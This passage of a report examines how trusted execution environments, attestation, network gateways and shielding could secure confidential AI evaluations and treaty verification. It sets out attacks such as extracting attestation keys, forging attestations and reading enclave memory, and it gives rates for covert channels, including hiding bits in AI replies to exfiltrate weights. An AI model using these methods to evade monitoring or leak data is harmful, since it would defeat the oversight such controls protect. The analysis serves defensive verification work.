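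In some cases the researchers obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status, so requiring the latest firmware would not have prevented the attack. With these keys, an attacker could also defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs and run AI workloads without any enclave protection while the attestation still looked valid.

Some attacks don't require physical access. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists three attacks from 2024: TDXdown and Heckler, which target TDX, and HyperTheft, which extracted a model's weights by studying encrypted data. In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD's processors check microcode updates, which could let an attacker load malicious microcode on a machine using SEV-SNP. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, and the parties can then refuse to use machines without it.

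TEE.fail is different because its targets were never meant to withstand physical attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because such attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. SecurityWeek reports that Intel also published an advisory, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to fix the problem.

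This position is consistent with AMD's technical documents, but it leaves a large gap in protection when the parties are rivals. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* points out that enclaves are supposed to protect people who upload data to servers they do not control. Someone else always has physical access to those servers. A customer may reasonably trust a large cloud company not to attach equipment to its machines, but a rival has a much stronger motive to do so.

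### Reading the memory or forging the attestation

An attacker who reads an enclave's memory bypasses the filter and gets the weights or the tests, even though the correct filter runs, the attestation is accurate and the six grades are real. There is no useful limit on how much can leak this way. The attacker needs access to the particular machine that holds the secrets.

An attacker who has extracted an attestation key can forge an attestation on an ordinary computer, without an enclave, by signing a report that contains the agreed filter's hash. The attacker can then read the secrets that the other party sends to that computer and invent the grades.

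Instead of stealing a key from the machine that the parties chose for the evaluation, an attacker could buy a suitable server, extract its key in private and use that key elsewhere until the manufacturer revokes it. The parties can prevent this by accepting reports only from one identified chip, but they would also have to guard that chip, ideally from the moment they bought it, because this check would not help if somebody had already extracted the chip's key.

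Who holds the machine therefore determines who bears the risk:

- If the developer holds it, the weights stay at home, but the evaluator risks losing its tests and receiving forged grades.
- If the evaluator holds it, the tests stay at home, but the developer risks losing its weights.
- If a cloud company holds it, both parties depend on that company's staff and physical security.

The 2026 pilot with Gemini ran on TDX in Google's own cloud, so the TEE.fail results mean that AVERI was relying on Google's good conduct as well as on the technology. Two companies with a contract and reputations to protect may accept this, particularly if the evaluator can replace its tests afterwards, but two hostile states probably would not.

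### A gateway without a jointly trusted chip

Some researchers would rather control the cables and the building than rely on an enclave. Cankaya and colleagues designed a secure gateway for a treaty in which one state, the prover, must show another, the verifier, that its data centre runs only declared work. The gateway would carry all traffic and send hashes of it to the verifier, which could later demand that the prover account for a random sample.

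Hiding messages in ordinary network traffic is easy. Each connection has a port number, which helps a computer direct incoming data to the right program. An outsider who makes 1,000 requests a second, choosing port 5000 or 5001 for each, can send more than ten megabytes of hidden data a day into the data centre. Connections that start inside can use more than 28,000 port numbers, so each choice can carry nearly 15 bits out.

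The gateway removes this freedom in two ways:

1. It overwrites port numbers and similar fields with random values, and sets unused bytes to zero. Each party commits to its own random numbers before either reveals them, and the gateway combines the two sets so that neither party can control the result.
2. It collects the packets, the small units in which networks send data, and releases them on a fixed schedule.

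The gateway uses passive optical splitters so that neither party has to trust the other's chips. The splitters divide the light in a fibre and send both parties the same signal. The verifier's chip calculates the hashes, and the prover uses its copy of the signal to confirm that nothing else leaves. The prover's chip controls when the hashes go out, and the verifier uses a copy to confirm that the prover has not changed them. Both parties still have to inspect the splitters, but these are much simpler than a processor.

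With a schedule alone, an attacker could still send some information through timing. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a 100-gigabit link can carry up to 625,000 small packets in each 10-millisecond window. An attacker could send about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits a second, by varying the number of packets, and much more by varying their order. The gateway would therefore fix both, leaving the opening and closing of connections as the main remaining way to leak information.

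Faked hardware failures could send an estimated 1,000 bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The gateway could obscure this signal by adding fake failures of its own. The AI's replies could still leak far more. If an attacker could hide 0.1 bits in each token, the cluster could send 40 million bits a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. A release record with six grades avoids this problem because it contains no free text.

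Nobody has built the gateway, but Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 million bits a second. A real link may carry 100 billion. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The plan seems feasible because similar devices already clean up traffic at high speed, but the complete design still needs testing against skilled attackers.

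A confidential evaluation could use a much simpler arrangement, in which the developer's own chip takes the signed record from the enclave and sends it to the evaluator in a fresh packet at the agreed time. The evaluator would check the signature, so the chip couldn't change a grade unnoticed. A chip supplied by the evaluator could do the same for the developer's copy.

### Shielding that allows a small leak

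A gateway helps only if data can't get out another way, such as by radio, sound or the power supply. MIRI's report surveys these routes and proposes a defence for existing data centres. The defence is meant to limit hidden communication to a few thousand bits a second, since blocking all of it would be much more expensive.

The calculation uses a standard formula for the maximum rate of a noisy channel:

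C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the number of bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, and S and N are the strengths of the signal and the noise. The defender can reduce S with metal walls and filters, and increase N by transmitting random noise. To limit a channel a billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the hidden signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

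The defence would surround each group of eight server racks with sheet metal and filter its power cables. Air gaps would stop vibrations, and cooling water would fall through open air so that its pipes couldn't carry sound or electrical signals out. Sensors would monitor for unexpected transmissions. Guards and random inspections would check for hidden equipment and might also expose devices used for an attack like TEE.fail.

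MIRI estimates the materials would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per group, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would add to that, and taking ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. The estimates come from three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype. The report says potential members of an agreement would probably want to build one and attack it first.

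The target suits the treaty MIRI has in mind, because stealing a 70-billion-parameter model at 5,000 bits a second would take more than three years. The target also assumes that the prover has a lot to lose from being caught even once, so the defence can rely on detecting attacks as well as blocking them.

The same leak would be far too large for a confidential evaluation, because a secret test with 1,000 questions of 100 characters each contains about 800,000 bits.

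| Hidden channel | Estimated rate | Time to send a 128-bit key | Time to send the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked failures in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs | 1,000 bits a day | 3 hours | More than 2 years |
| Shielding that meets MIRI's target | 5,000 bits a second | 0.03 seconds | Under 3 minutes |
| Replies from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs | 40 million bits a second | A few millionths of a second | 0.02 seconds |

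Shielding also works only against people outside it. If a developer's staff could enter the metal enclosure, they could collect the signals there. The parties would have to control access jointly, as Harack and colleagues propose for a neutral data centre, and search everyone who left.

Joint control would not show that the processors had not been compromised before they arrived. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Their gateway avoids the problem because each party relies on its own chips for a few simple tasks. Running a large model is more complex, so at least one party's secrets still have to pass through processors it cannot fully check.
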